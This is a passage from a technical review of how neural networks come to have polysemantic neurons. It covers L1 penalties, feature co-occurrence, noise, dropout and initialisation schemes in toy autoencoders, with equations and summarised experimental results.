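The equations give a rough estimate of the boundary between benign and malign collisions. Suppose that two features appear together q times for every time each appears alone, that their encodings have length close to 1, and that they share one neuron with weights a and −b. On inputs with both features, each encoding partly cancels the other, and gradient descent reduces the cancellation by favouring each feature's weights on other neurons. Relative to those weights, a shrinks at a rate of about qb², compared with b² in a malign collision. Co-occurrence therefore turns a benign collision into a malign one that acts at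 q times the usual rate.

The L1 penalty has the opposite effect because it removes the smaller weights to which the feature could move. Late in the competition, when only a few weights remain, it removes them at a rate of order λ. The features should therefore tend to separate if q is well above λ and stay together if q is well below it.

For two features that occur independently with probability p, q is roughly p. If each feature is present in one input out of a hundred and λ is 0.05, the penalty is stronger than the effect of co-occurrence, and the features will probably share a neuron. With λ = 0.00001, the value in the simulation of a single encoding, co-occurrence is about a thousand times stronger relative to the penalty than it needs to be to matter. Lecomte's reply is therefore incomplete, because even if unrelated features rarely occur together, the outcome depends on how rarely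 they do so compared with the strength of the penalty. This estimate considers only two features, so it can't replace the experiment that the commenter asked for, which would train the same autoencoder on inputs with several features and count the polysemantic neurons as co-occurrence becomes more frequent.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, found that co-occurrence encourages features to share a latent in sparse autoencoders with too few latents or a tight limit on how many can be active. Suppose that only one latent may be active and the input contains two features in perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. A latent for one feature leaves a squared error of 1, while a latent that points along their sum reconstructs both exactly. The more often the two features appear together, the more the combined latent reduces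 the average error.

In one toy example from Mencattini and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder has three latents, of which two can be active at once, and the data contain four features, each present with probability 0.2. The autoencoder starts out nearly monosemantic, but training rotates its latents into mixtures of features because this reduces the error. The researchers conclude that such latents are polysemantic "by design, not by accident".

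The two results are compatible. Features in the sparse autoencoder share a latent with the same sign, so their contributions add when both are present, while features in the toy autoencoder share a neuron with opposite signs, so their contributions cancel. The sparse autoencoder also has no spare latents, or may not activate enough of them, whereas the toy autoencoder leaves some neurons unused.

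### A ReLU on the hidden neurons

Benign collisions are possible only because the toy autoencoder's hidden layer is linear. A neuron's activation can therefore be positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the ReLU at the output can separate the two by sign.

When two rare features share a neuron with opposite signs, an output ReLU can recover them much better than a linear decoder can. Shi and colleagues calculate how well different decoders read two independent features that share one dimension in this way. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each feature is present. This is about 99% when p is 0.01. A researcher who used a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a feature from a network's activations, could therefore get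 a poor score on such a neuron even though the network reads both features almost perfectly.

If a ReLU is added to the hidden layer, feature 2 still has the weight −1, but its activation and output become zero. The squared error when feature 2 appears alone rises from 0 to 1. To represent feature 2, the network needs a positive weight, and if that weight is on a neuron that already represents feature 1, the collision is malign. Each neuron then has only one usable place instead of two, and the kind of sharing that the experiment measured disappears.

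This matters because most real networks apply a nonlinear function to their neurons. Katta, another commenter on the forum, asked whether the features in the toy model were aligned closely enough with the neurons, and thought a demonstration with a nonlinear hidden layer and more neurons than features would be more principled. The trained weights were all close to 0, 1 or −1, which addresses the question about alignment but does not show that incidental polysemanticity would still occur with a ReLU in the hidden layer.

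*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes another way for two features to share a neuron without harm. If the features never occur in the same context, later layers could use the context to tell them apart. Suppose a neuron responds positively both to a French word and to a programming command. If other neurons indicate whether the text is French or code, the next layer can distinguish the two. This kind of sharing does not need negative activations, so a hidden ReLU would not rule it out. The tied autoencoder cannot do this on single-feature inputs, because they provide no separate context.

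*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test with both a hidden ReLU and co-occurring properties. It studies networks whose hidden activations cannot be negative and carry a penalty proportional to their square, unlike an L1 penalty. Its theory determines whether the representation with the lowest penalty gives each variable its own neurons or mixes several variables on one.

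A neuron that mixes two variables has the activation w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, where the constant b must be large enough to keep the activation from going negative. Suppose that the variables are uncorrelated, average zero and never fall below −1, and that both weights are 1. On separate neurons, each variable needs a constant of 1, so the total penalty for the constants is 1² + 1² = 2. If both variables are ever at −1 together, a mixed neuron needs a constant of 2, and the penalty is 2² = 4. If their sum never falls below −1.2, a constant of 1.2 is enough, and the penalty is 1.2² = 1.44, which is lower than for separate neurons.

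A single input can therefore determine whether the best representation gives two variables separate neurons or mixes them, because the constant must be large enough for every input, however rare. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing one data point changed the best representation from separate to mixed. When two variables are independent, however, every combination of their extreme values can occur, and separate neurons are best.

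That result describes the representation with the lowest penalty, and chance sharing happens when training fails to reach it. But Dorrell and colleagues also trained networks with a hidden ReLU. In one task, the network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Each answer was a number from one to nine. When the two answers were independent, the hidden neurons specialised in one or the other. Removing combinations of extreme values from the data made the neurons increasingly mix the two answers, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not. Without the penalties and the ReLU, the neurons did not specialise.

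In these runs, gradient descent found the separate arrangement from random starting weights, which suggests that chance sharing is not inevitable. But the runs are only loosely comparable to the toy autoencoder. Two variables with nine values each are very different from hundreds of mostly absent features, and a squared penalty does not remove small weights the way an L1 penalty does. A score that measures specialisation across a whole layer could also miss a few shared neurons, and the collision count predicts only a few when the layer is much wider than the number of features.

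## Can noise alone push features onto single neurons?

Like the L1 penalty, random noise in the hidden neurons can make features share a neuron by chance, as Lecomte and colleagues showed with theory and experiments. Whether it does depends on the noise's distribution and where it enters the network. Gaussian noise in the toy autoencoder's hidden layer does not favour any neuron, while dropout, the most familiar kind of noise in practice, tends to spread features over many neurons.

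Noise here means randomness that enters throughout training, whereas the random starting weights are drawn only once. Activation noise is a new random number added to a neuron's activation each time the network processes an input. Averaged over many draws, it adds a term to the loss, so it can change which weights are best. Gradient noise arises because each training step usually estimates the loss from a small random batch of examples. It averages to zero, so it disturbs the path of training without changing the loss. The equations for the toy autoencoder use all n inputs at every step, so they contain no gradient noise.

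If every neuron receives the same kind of activation noise, the noise may favour putting a feature on a single neuron, but it can't favour neuron 3 over neuron 7. The starting weights determine which neuron represents the feature, unless two weights are so close that a few noise draws decide between them. An experimenter could distinguish the effects of the starting weights and the noise by giving each its own seed and checking whether a feature changes neurons when only the noise seed changes.

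### Why the amount of noise is not enough

Suppose that the toy autoencoder has no L1 penalty and that each hidden neuron k receives independent noise ξ_k with mean zero and variance σ². When only feature i is present, the readout for feature j before the final ReLU is

W_i · W_j + Σ_k W_jk ξ_k.

The noise in this readout has variance σ²‖W_j‖², which is the same for the encodings (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) because both have length 1.

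Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) showed in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* that with a linear decoder and squared error, independent noise on the hidden neurons adds exactly its variance times the squared outgoing weights to the expected loss. Without the output ReLU, noise of constant variance in the toy autoencoder would only penalise the squares of the weights, which does not concentrate encodings on single neurons. Such noise can therefore favour single neurons only through the output ReLU.

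Poole and colleagues found a different effect when the noise grows with the activation. If its variance equals the activation, the extra term is proportional to the activation itself, like an L1 penalty, and drives many non-negative activations to zero. They point out that cortical neurons have roughly this kind of noise.

### How the shape of the noise matters

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's variance comes from rare, large values. It is the average fourth power of the noise divided by σ⁴. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the excess kurtosis κ is the kurtosis minus 3. Noise that is always +σ or −σ has no rare, large values, and its κ of −2 is the lowest possible.

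A feature on one neuron receives that neuron's noise unchanged. A feature spread over many neurons receives a sum of independent noises, and such sums are close to normal whatever the individual noises look like. The fourth cumulant, which is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance, measures the difference. For the readout of feature j it equals

κσ⁴ Σ_k W_jk⁴.

For an encoding of length 1, the sum of fourth powers is 1 if the encoding is on a single neuron, 0.5 if it is split equally between two neurons, and 1/m if it is spread equally over m neurons. With Gaussian noise, κ is zero, so the fourth cumulant is zero for every encoding. Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance has the same distribution after any rotation of the hidden layer, so it cannot create a privileged basis here.

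The shape of the noise matters for absent features because of the output ReLU. An absent feature's readout should be zero or less, and the ReLU removes any noise too small to push it above zero. Suppose W_i · W_j = −σ. If feature j is encoded on a single neuron, the two-valued noise never makes the output positive, so the error is zero. If its encoding is spread over many neurons, the noise is nearly normal and exceeds σ about 16% of the time, and the expected squared error is about 0.075σ².

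For a smaller negative dot product, −d, the ReLU reduces the expected error by roughly d times the average size of the noise in the readout. That average size depends on the distribution and on the number of neurons the encoding uses:

| Noise | κ | One neuron | Two neurons equally | Many neurons equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | −2 | 1.00σ | 0.71σ | 0.80σ |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.87σ | 0.82σ | 0.80σ |
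| Gaussian | 0 | 0.80σ | 0.80σ | 0.80σ |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 3 | 0.71σ | 0.75σ | 0.80σ |

A larger number means a larger reduction in error. Two-valued and uniform noise favour putting a feature on a single neuron, while Laplace noise favours spreading it across several. But kurtosis is only a rough guide, because with two-valued noise, splitting a feature equally between two neurons is worse than either using one neuron or spreading it across many.

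An encoding with two unequal weights a and b shows why such a split doesn't last. Under two-valued noise, the average size of the noise in the readout is σ times the larger of |a| and |b|, or 0.8σ for weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Increasing the larger weight at the expense of the smaller one lowers the error, so the noise produces a winner-takes-all dynamic without any L1 penalty.

### What the noise needs first

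This preference appears only when dot products are mostly negative. For encodings of length 1 and symmetric noise, the expected errors at the dot products d and −d add up to σ² + d², whatever the shape of the noise. Positive and negative dot products are equally common at initialisation, so the effects of shape cancel on average. Interference then removes the positive dot products. Noise pushes the dot products slightly below zero, because a small negative value protects an absent feature's output from the noise.

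The encodings cannot all point far away from one another. For encodings of length 1, a feature's dot products with all the others add up to at least −1 on average, because the squared length of the sum of all the encodings cannot be negative. With 256 features, the average dot product can therefore be no lower than about −0.004. It reaches this minimum when each feature has a large weight on its own neuron and a tiny negative weight on every other neuron. Under an L1 penalty, those tiny weights would be exactly zero.

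In a wide layer, the pressure towards single neurons also starts out very weak. For an encoding spread over many neurons, and for d much smaller than σ, the main effect of kurtosis on the expected error is

κσd Σ_k W_jk⁴ / (12√(2π)).

When κ is negative, this term pushes each weight up in proportion to its cube, so larger weights grow proportionally faster. The term is also proportional to σ, so more noise speeds up this growth. But in a layer of 1,000 neurons, the sum of the weights' fourth powers is only about 0.003 at initialisation. A typical weight is smaller in a wider layer and grows more slowly, so concentration should take longer there. By contrast, the timescale under an L1 penalty hardly depends on width.

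More noise helps only up to a point, because each readout picks up noise on all n inputs, including the n − 1 in which its feature is absent. If the dot products are close to zero, the best squared length of an encoding is about 1 − σ²(n + 1)/4. With 256 features, this is 0.97 for σ = 0.02 but only 0.36 for σ = 0.1. Above σ = 0.125, the network does better by representing nothing.

Noise also affects whether features benefit from sharing a neuron. When only two features exist, placing them on one neuron with opposite signs lowers the expected error, because whichever feature is present holds the other's output firmly at zero. With 256 features and σ = 0.02, sharing a neuron lowers the expected error by about 0.0002 per feature, while slight negative overlaps with all the other features lower it by about 0.018. A feature can't have both, because anything that overlaps negatively with one member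 of a shared pair overlaps positively with the other. The arrangement with the lowest loss therefore puts the features on separate neurons, and any sharing that remains is left over from the starting weights. Shi and colleagues similarly describe noise as preserving an arrangement that random initialisation produced. It is less clear how durable such sharing is without an L1 penalty to hold an unused neuron's weights at zero.

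### Noise on the inputs

In the earlier *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) instead added Gaussian noise to a network's inputs and trained it to reconstruct the clean versions. The data were small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, either as raw pixels or as lists of 256 numbers computed by another network. The main network had 10,000 hidden neurons, each with a ReLU and a bias, and was trained without an L1 penalty. As the noise increased, fewer neurons were active on any one input, and in the main experiments no neurons were dead (inactive on every input). Networks trained on noisy pixels also developed neurons that detect edges, much like those in the visual cortex.

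The mechanism depends on the hidden ReLU. A neuron whose weighted sum is far below zero stays off despite the noise, so it adds no error to the output. Training therefore gives neurons negative biases that keep them off by default. When a neuron must be active, its sum should jump well above zero, where noise is unlikely to switch it off. Two active neurons with similar incoming weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up. This encourages neurons to specialise in different parts of the data.

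The effect does not require noise with negative excess kurtosis, since it also appeared with Gaussian noise and with Laplace noise, which would favour spreading in the toy autoencoder. The hidden ReLU already singles out the neuron axes and the biases let each neuron stay off, whereas the toy autoencoder has neither. Replacing the ReLU with sigmoid or tanh, which flatten at both ends, generally removed the effect. The training procedure also mattered, since plain gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches could leave about half the neurons active on the easier dataset.

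Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language model with the GPT-2 design and three MLP layers, adding noise before each one. With noise of standard deviation 3, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. The layers stayed sparse after they removed the noise, and the model performed about as well as one trained without it.

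The researchers suggested that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity. These percentages can't show whether it does, because they measure how often neurons are active, not how many features each one represents. A neuron that is active on 2% of inputs could respond to one feature that occurs in 2% of inputs or to two unrelated features that each occur in 1%.

### Dropout

Dropout sets each hidden activation to zero with probability r during training, and usually divides the remaining ones by 1 − r to keep the average unchanged. A feature that relies on one neuron disappears whenever that neuron drops out. In the toy autoencoder, the variance of a present feature's own readout is

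r/(1 − r) · Σ_k W_ik⁴.

This is the same sum of fourth powers as in the kurtosis argument, but here a concentrated encoding has higher error. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance is 1 when a feature is on one neuron, 0.5 when it is split equally between two, and 0.01 when it is split equally among 100.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a related result for linear autoencoders with tied weights. In every network that minimises the loss under dropout, the incoming weight vectors of all hidden neurons have the same length. Such a network uses every neuron if it represents anything, so the shared arrangement, which leaves a neuron empty, could not be the best solution.

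A network can use every neuron without giving each one a single feature. With two features and four neurons, each feature could have two neurons to itself, or both could be spread over all four, with signs that keep their encodings at right angles. The penalty that Mianjy and colleagues derived is the same for both arrangements. The toy autoencoder's output ReLU favours spreading, because it removes about half the interference that dropout causes between the spread features. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the expected squared error per input is 0.5 with separate pairs of neurons and 0.375 with full spreading. Dropout can thus favour polysemantic neurons for a reason unrelated to chance, even when there are spare neurons.

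Marshall and Kirchner found in 2024 that dropout made neurons more polysemantic by forcing features to be redundant, which fits this calculation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) cites their result and tests whether dropout also changes the number of features. The experiment trained small networks on three tasks, each to report whether a group of four bits contained an odd number of ones. The hidden layers had between 16 and 128 neurons, and dropout rates ran from 0 to 0.9. As dropout increased, the effective number of features fell by up to half, most sharply in the narrow networks. The proposed explanation is that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network drops its less essential features. Neurons can therefore become more polysemantic even as the network represents fewer features.

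The results differ again when a network has fewer neurons than features. In *superposition and dropout*, a forum post, a network with two hidden neurons and five sparse features arranged the features in a regular pentagon when trained without dropout. With a dropout rate of 0.4, it instead placed features along the neuron axes, with at most two per axis and opposite signs for each pair, and did not represent all five. Its reconstructions were worse, but a network trained without dropout and stopped at the same error still had much more superposition.

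Another post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, measured the direction of the longest encoding in many such networks. Without dropout, it was equally likely to point in any direction. Low dropout rates turned the encodings away from the neuron axes, and rates above about 50% aligned them with the axes. The effect was weak or absent when features were present most of the time. The direction may be so sensitive to the settings because different directions can have the same expected error. For example, if each input contains one feature and the network has no biases, four features arranged as two opposite pairs on two neurons have exactly the same expected error under dropout whether the pairs lie on the neuron axes or at 45 degrees to them. Details such as the biases and how often features occur together then determine the outcome.

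Dropout is also less common in language models than it used to be. GPT-2 and BERT, from around 2019, used a rate of 0.1, well below the rates at which features lined up with neurons in these toy networks. No dropout was reported for the later LLaMA models.

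## Can starting weights and biases be chosen so that each feature gets its own neuron?

In the toy autoencoder, it is easy to give each feature its own neuron. If feature 1 starts with a large weight on neuron 1, feature 2 with a large weight on neuron 2, and so on, with much smaller random weights everywhere else, each feature keeps the neuron it started on. This works only because the experimenter knows the features and has made each one an input coordinate. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so a useful starting scheme has to work without one.

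### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found such a scheme a year before the work on incidental polysemanticity appeared. Their main task has 512 features. Each is present with probability 1/64, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average input contains eight features. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list of feature strengths, f, into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover f from them. It computes

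h = ReLU(APf + b), y = Ch,

where A and C are separate weight matrices, b is a list of biases and the loss is the squared distance between y and f. The hidden layer has 1,024 neurons, or two per feature. Input dimensions are scarce in this task, but neurons are not.

Biases matter because 512 features are compressed into 64 dimensions. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/8 in magnitude, so a neuron whose incoming weights point along one feature's direction also receives input from the other 511. Most of these inputs are weak, but the largest is nearly 0.4 of full strength. Without a bias, the neuron would respond to about half of all features, but a bias of −0.4 would make it output zero whenever one of the others appeared alone.

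To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues present each feature alone at full strength and divide the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations:

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j)),

where F_j is the input that contains only feature j. (A tiny constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero when a neuron never activates.) A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if its score exceeds 0.999. Because the score uses one feature at a time, a neuron could pass and still respond to a combination of features that are each too weak to activate it alone.

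The first experiment started all the biases near zero and varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of the gradient steps. The final losses were indistinguishable, or at most slightly lower at high learning rates, but the hidden layers were very different. Higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons and more negative biases. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many of the neurons responded to most of the features.

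These neurons differ from the shared neurons in the toy autoencoder, which each represent two features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the most polysemantic networks compute, so it would be premature to attribute their polysemanticity to chance collisions. But in these networks too, the loss does not determine whether each feature gets its own neuron.

The researchers suspected, without much confidence, that the solutions lie in separate basins, regions of weight space from which training ends in the same kind of solution. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, the randomness of training should keep moving networks along it after the loss had levelled off, but the researchers saw little such movement. This argument is not very strong, because the number of monosemantic neurons in the largest networks did keep rising after that point. A better test would be to reorder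 the neurons of one trained network to match another's as closely as possible, then measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. High loss along that line would suggest separate basins, although a curved path of low loss could still connect them.

In the best run, about 517 neurons were monosemantic or nearly so, and each of the 512 features had at least one of them. If each of these neurons had taken a feature at random, about 186 features would have had none. This differs from the toy autoencoder, where the number of shared neurons was about what random placement predicts. Something in the training process in the best run steers neurons towards features that still lack one. A plausible cause is that once one neuron recovers a feature well, little error remains to pull a second neuron towards it.

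### Starting with silent neurons

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried making the initial biases negative by subtracting 1 from the usual small random values.

At the start of training, a neuron's weighted input is typically about √ε in size, where ε is the frequency of each feature. For ε = 1/64 this is 0.125, so with a bias of −1, almost no input activates any neuron. A small change in an inactive ReLU neuron's weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training stalls.

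To get training started, the researchers apply weight decay to the biases alone. This shrinks each bias a little towards zero at every step, until a few inputs can activate a few neurons.

The paper does not explain what happens next, but much of it follows from the ReLU. Suppose the bias has risen to −0.5. A neuron is then active only when its weighted input exceeds 0.5, which happens when the input contains features that its random starting weights match unusually well. Only these inputs change its weights. The feature with the strongest match is present in them more often than any other, so the weights tend to align with it. The neuron then responds more strongly to that feature, while the bias still keeps it inactive on most other inputs. If the bias starts near zero instead, each neuron is active on about half of all inputs from the first step, and nearly every feature affects its weights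 at once.

Training again enlarges a chance difference, but here each neuron starts out responding weakly to many features and ends up responding to one.

Jermyn and colleagues switch the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network is at a minimum of the ordinary loss. The method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, including very low ones, and their loss was equal to or slightly lower than that of networks trained without it. It also worked on a task in which the network had to output a second random compression of the features instead of the features themselves.

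The exact starting bias hardly matters as long as it is below about −√ε. Below that value, between 30% and 50% of the neurons became monosemantic, which is 0.6 to 1 per feature. Above it, the number dropped quickly. The researchers checked this for frequencies ε from 1/16 to 1/256, over which the threshold moves from −0.25 to about −0.06. The result fits the mechanism, because a bias smaller in magnitude than the typical weighted input cannot keep a neuron selective. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the exact starting bias matters more, and the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at starting biases near −1.

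### When the method fails

How fast the biases decay matters more than their starting value. If they shrink faster than the network learns, they are close to zero before the neurons have specialised. This is more likely when features are rare, because the network sees each of them less often and learns more slowly.

Very common features cause a different problem. Monosemanticity peaked at a feature frequency of about 1/32 and had almost disappeared at 1/4, when an average input contains 128 features. The 64 input numbers can't determine the strengths of 128 features exactly, however many neurons the hidden layer has, so the network learns an approximation that uses polysemantic neurons.

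The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which a network with 2,048 neurons received the compressed difference between two lists of feature strengths and had to output the absolute value of each entry. Several runs that started with a bias of −1 ended up largely polysemantic, but raising the learning rate or slowing the decay helped. The researchers attribute the polysemanticity to the task taking longer to learn, which means the biases pass too quickly through the range in which neurons can specialise.

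On this task, the more monosemantic networks also had lower losses. Some runs failed to reach a lower-loss solution even though the layer had enough neurons for it, so this task provides better evidence that the training path matters than the equal-loss results do.

Even the most successful runs on the main task kept some polysemantic neurons. In the networks that started with negative biases, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases and responded to many features, one more than the 64 input dimensions. With 32 input dimensions there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130. They let the network respond to weak signals. A weak signal for a feature is usually interference, but occasionally the feature is present, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. The monosemantic neurons output nothing until their feature reaches a strength of about 0.4, but the polysemantic neurons together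 raise every feature's output slightly, in proportion to its apparent strength. This is nearly a linear calculation on 64 numbers, so it needs about 64 neurons, though the researchers could not explain the extra one.

A second monosemantic neuron for the same feature can also be useful, because each ReLU allows one bend in the relation between the feature's true strength and the network's output. With two neurons, the output can stay flat for weak signals, rise steeply through the ambiguous range and then follow strong signals closely. So the arrangement that is easiest to interpret, with exactly one neuron per feature and no mixed neurons, would not be the best for this task.

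### Changing the start or changing the loss

Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks whose biases started near zero, with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. The best of these were about as monosemantic as the network with a negative starting bias and no penalty, but their loss on the task was similar or slightly higher.

An L1 penalty changes the loss to favour solutions with fewer active neurons. If the penalty is too strong, the network performs worse on the task, and if it is too weak, more neurons stay polysemantic. A negative starting bias leaves the loss unchanged but affects which minimum training reaches. It does not reduce final performance when the minima are equally good, but it cannot correct training that drifts into the wrong basin. An experimenter can use both methods.

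An L1 penalty can help here because the hidden ReLU prevents features from sharing a neuron with opposite signs. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, the penalty leads features to share neurons.

It is less clear whether networks can have monosemantic neurons outside such tasks without losing performance or needing more compute. *Engineering Monosemanticity* found no loss in performance when neurons outnumbered features, but a wider layer takes more compute to run. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, says it is unsettled whether monosemanticity should be encouraged at all. It cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity and model capacity rose together.

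### The balance between incoming and outgoing weights

Besides the biases, an experimenter can change the relative scale of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without knowing the features. In a network where these weights are separate, multiplying a ReLU neuron's outgoing weight by 10 and dividing its incoming weights by 10 leaves its contribution to the output unchanged before training, but changes how fast it learns.

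Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, showed that the difference a² − ‖w‖² can decide which neuron learns a feature, where a is a neuron's outgoing weight and w is its vector of incoming weights. The gradient on w is proportional to a, and the same gradient turns a short vector more than a long one, so the direction of w changes at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖. In the limit of small steps, training leaves a² − ‖w‖² unchanged, so a neuron that starts with a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights keeps its advantage.

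In the main example, eight neurons learn to reproduce the output of a single fixed neuron, the teacher, whose incoming weights stand for the feature. All eight start with the same direction and the same contribution of 1/8. If they also share the same value of a² − ‖w‖², where a is a neuron's outgoing weight and w its incoming weights, they remain identical and each ends up producing an eighth of the output. If the value is instead +32 for one neuron and −32 for the other seven, the +32 neuron initially turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It aligns with the teacher and ends up producing the whole output, while the contributions of the other seven fall to zero. The two networks have the same outputs as each other at the start of training and again at the end.

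A head start alone would not guarantee this, but the favoured neuron also removes the error that would have driven the slower neurons to catch up. Wang proved this for normally distributed inputs, a sufficiently large imbalance and a starting direction within 60 degrees of the teacher's. The result supports the explanation suggested above for why neurons spread evenly over features, although the settings are very different.

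The losing neurons' outgoing weights go to zero, but their incoming weights do not, so they still activate on many inputs. A score based only on activations, such as r_i, would count them as part of the representation even though they contribute nothing to the output.

Wang also tested eight neurons with different starting directions and two features to learn. The favoured pair learned the features whether Wang chose neurons 1 and 4 or neurons 2 and 3, with the same starting directions and contributions. This worked for all 20 seeds at every imbalance tested. But when both favoured neurons started nearer the same feature, other neurons could keep part of the second feature, so the experimenter has to know roughly where the features are to choose the right neurons. Weight decay also gradually reduces the imbalance. The toy autoencoder doesn't allow the experimenter to choose an imbalance,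 because it uses the same weights in both directions.

Giving every neuron larger outgoing than incoming weights requires no knowledge of the features. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, studied this imbalance in linear networks with two hidden neurons. They described training as a race in which one neuron can finish learning before the other has properly begun, leaving the second nothing to learn. Two neurons with equal imbalances tend to share the learning, so the difference between their imbalances matters more than the average. In small nonlinear networks, unequal outgoing weights had the strongest influence on whether neurons specialised. Earlier work had attributed specialisation to the activation function, reporting that sigmoid-shaped functions produced it and ReLU did not. Jarvis and colleagues reversed both results by changing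 only the starting weights.

They also tried the idea on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. They used a β-VAE, an autoencoder with random noise in its hidden layer and a penalty that encourages separate hidden units for separate properties, and multiplied the starting weights of the encoder's earlier layers by a factor g and those of its last layer by 1/g. In an experiment with four seeds, values of g below 1 made the hidden units more specific to single properties, with very similar reconstruction loss. In a sparse autoencoder, larger starting weights out of the hidden layer made the activations much sparser without an L1 penalty but had no effect with one.

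Specialisation in these studies mostly means that one neuron represents a feature and the others stop representing it. This prevents a feature from spreading over many neurons, but does not by itself prevent collisions.

### Dividing the features in advance

Some schemes give parts of the network different features from the start. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using a small network made up of several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that decides which expert processes each input. When the router's starting weights sent one feature to each expert, each expert learned to represent only that feature, and represented it cleanly. When each expert started with a random group of five features, it cleanly represented only the most important one or more of them.

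A larger test used 100 features and ten experts with ten hidden dimensions each, and repeated the training 100 times for each kind of start. With standard random router weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. When the router started by assigning a group of features to each expert, the number fell to 335. Summed across its experts, each network represented an average of about seven features cleanly with the random start and about ten with the assigned one. The assignment helped, but ten is a small share of 100 features, and the network had enough hidden dimensions to give each feature its own. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" for features that overlap little with others in the same expert, and such features need not line up with individual neurons.

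Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, compared dividing neurons' incoming connections by known features with dividing them at random. Their networks had to report whether at least one of several groups of four inputs was fully switched on, and each group counts as a feature. With eight groups and eight neurons, an ordinary network reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron into two, divided its incoming connections between the copies and continued training, without increasing the total number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the division kept each group of inputs together and to 88.7% when it was random.

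The smaller gain is more relevant here because the random division needs no knowledge of the features. It also shows that layers with more neurons and fewer connections per neuron can work. Jermyn and colleagues had tried to make wide layers more efficient by removing connections at random from the start, but their losses rose considerably. Kong and colleagues, at least in their main experiments, began with a network that had already learned something and removed the smallest weights to stay within the allowed number of weights. However, the missing connections stay missing throughout training, so this method restricts the network as well as setting its starting point.

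### Orthogonal starts and L2 penalties

Orthogonal initialisation is a common scheme that draws random starting weights but makes the weight vectors perpendicular. In the toy autoencoder, perpendicular encodings do not interfere at the start, which removes one way for early training to reorder a feature's weights. It does not stop two features from favouring the same neuron. Take the encodings

W_1 = (0.71, 0.57, 0.42) and W_2 = (−0.71, 0.57, 0.42),

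which are perpendicular up to rounding. Both have their largest weight on neuron 1. Under an L1 penalty, the smaller weights shrink relative to the largest, the dot product becomes negative and interference never begins. Both features end up on neuron 1 with opposite signs, and the other two neurons are left empty. In a wide layer, random perpendicular encodings are almost the same as independent ones, so the number of collisions should hardly change.

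An informal experiment on a personal website comes closest to a direct test. It trained small networks with eight features and layers of 12 neurons, using ten seeds for each of eight combinations of settings. The combinations varied the starting weights (random or orthogonal), the penalty on the weights (L1, or L2, which is proportional to their squares), the activation function (ReLU or GELU) and the noise (two kinds). The experiment then used a sparse autoencoder with 16 latents to analyse each trained network. The outcome measure, called interference, adds up the squared overlaps between the directions of the autoencoder's latents, counting important features more heavily.

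The headline result is that interference was 17.9% lower with an L2 penalty than with an L1 penalty. But the networks in that comparison also differed in their activation function, GELU for one and ReLU for the other. The full results contain several comparisons in which only one setting changes:

| Setting changed | Settings held fixed | Interference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 penalty | Random start, ReLU, heavy-tailed noise | 9.11 to 8.35 | −8% |
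| Random to orthogonal start | L1, ReLU, uniform noise | 8.70 to 8.11 | −7% |
| Random to orthogonal start | L1, ReLU, heavy-tailed noise | 9.11 to 8.30 | −9% |
| Random to orthogonal start | L2, GELU, uniform noise | 7.14 to 6.49 | −9% |
| Uniform to heavy-tailed noise | Random start, L1, ReLU | 8.70 to 9.11 | +5% |
| Uniform to heavy-tailed noise | Orthogonal start, L1, ReLU | 8.11 to 8.30 | +2% |
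| Uniform to heavy-tailed noise | Orthogonal start, L2, GELU | 6.49 to 6.37 | −2% |

With ReLU in both networks, the benefit of the L2 penalty is less than half the headline figure. No two networks differ only in their activation function. The baseline results had a standard deviation of 1.45 across seeds, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.65. The effects of the penalty and of the orthogonal start are each only about that large. All three comparisons of starting weights favour orthogonal initialisation, which is weak evidence that it helps.

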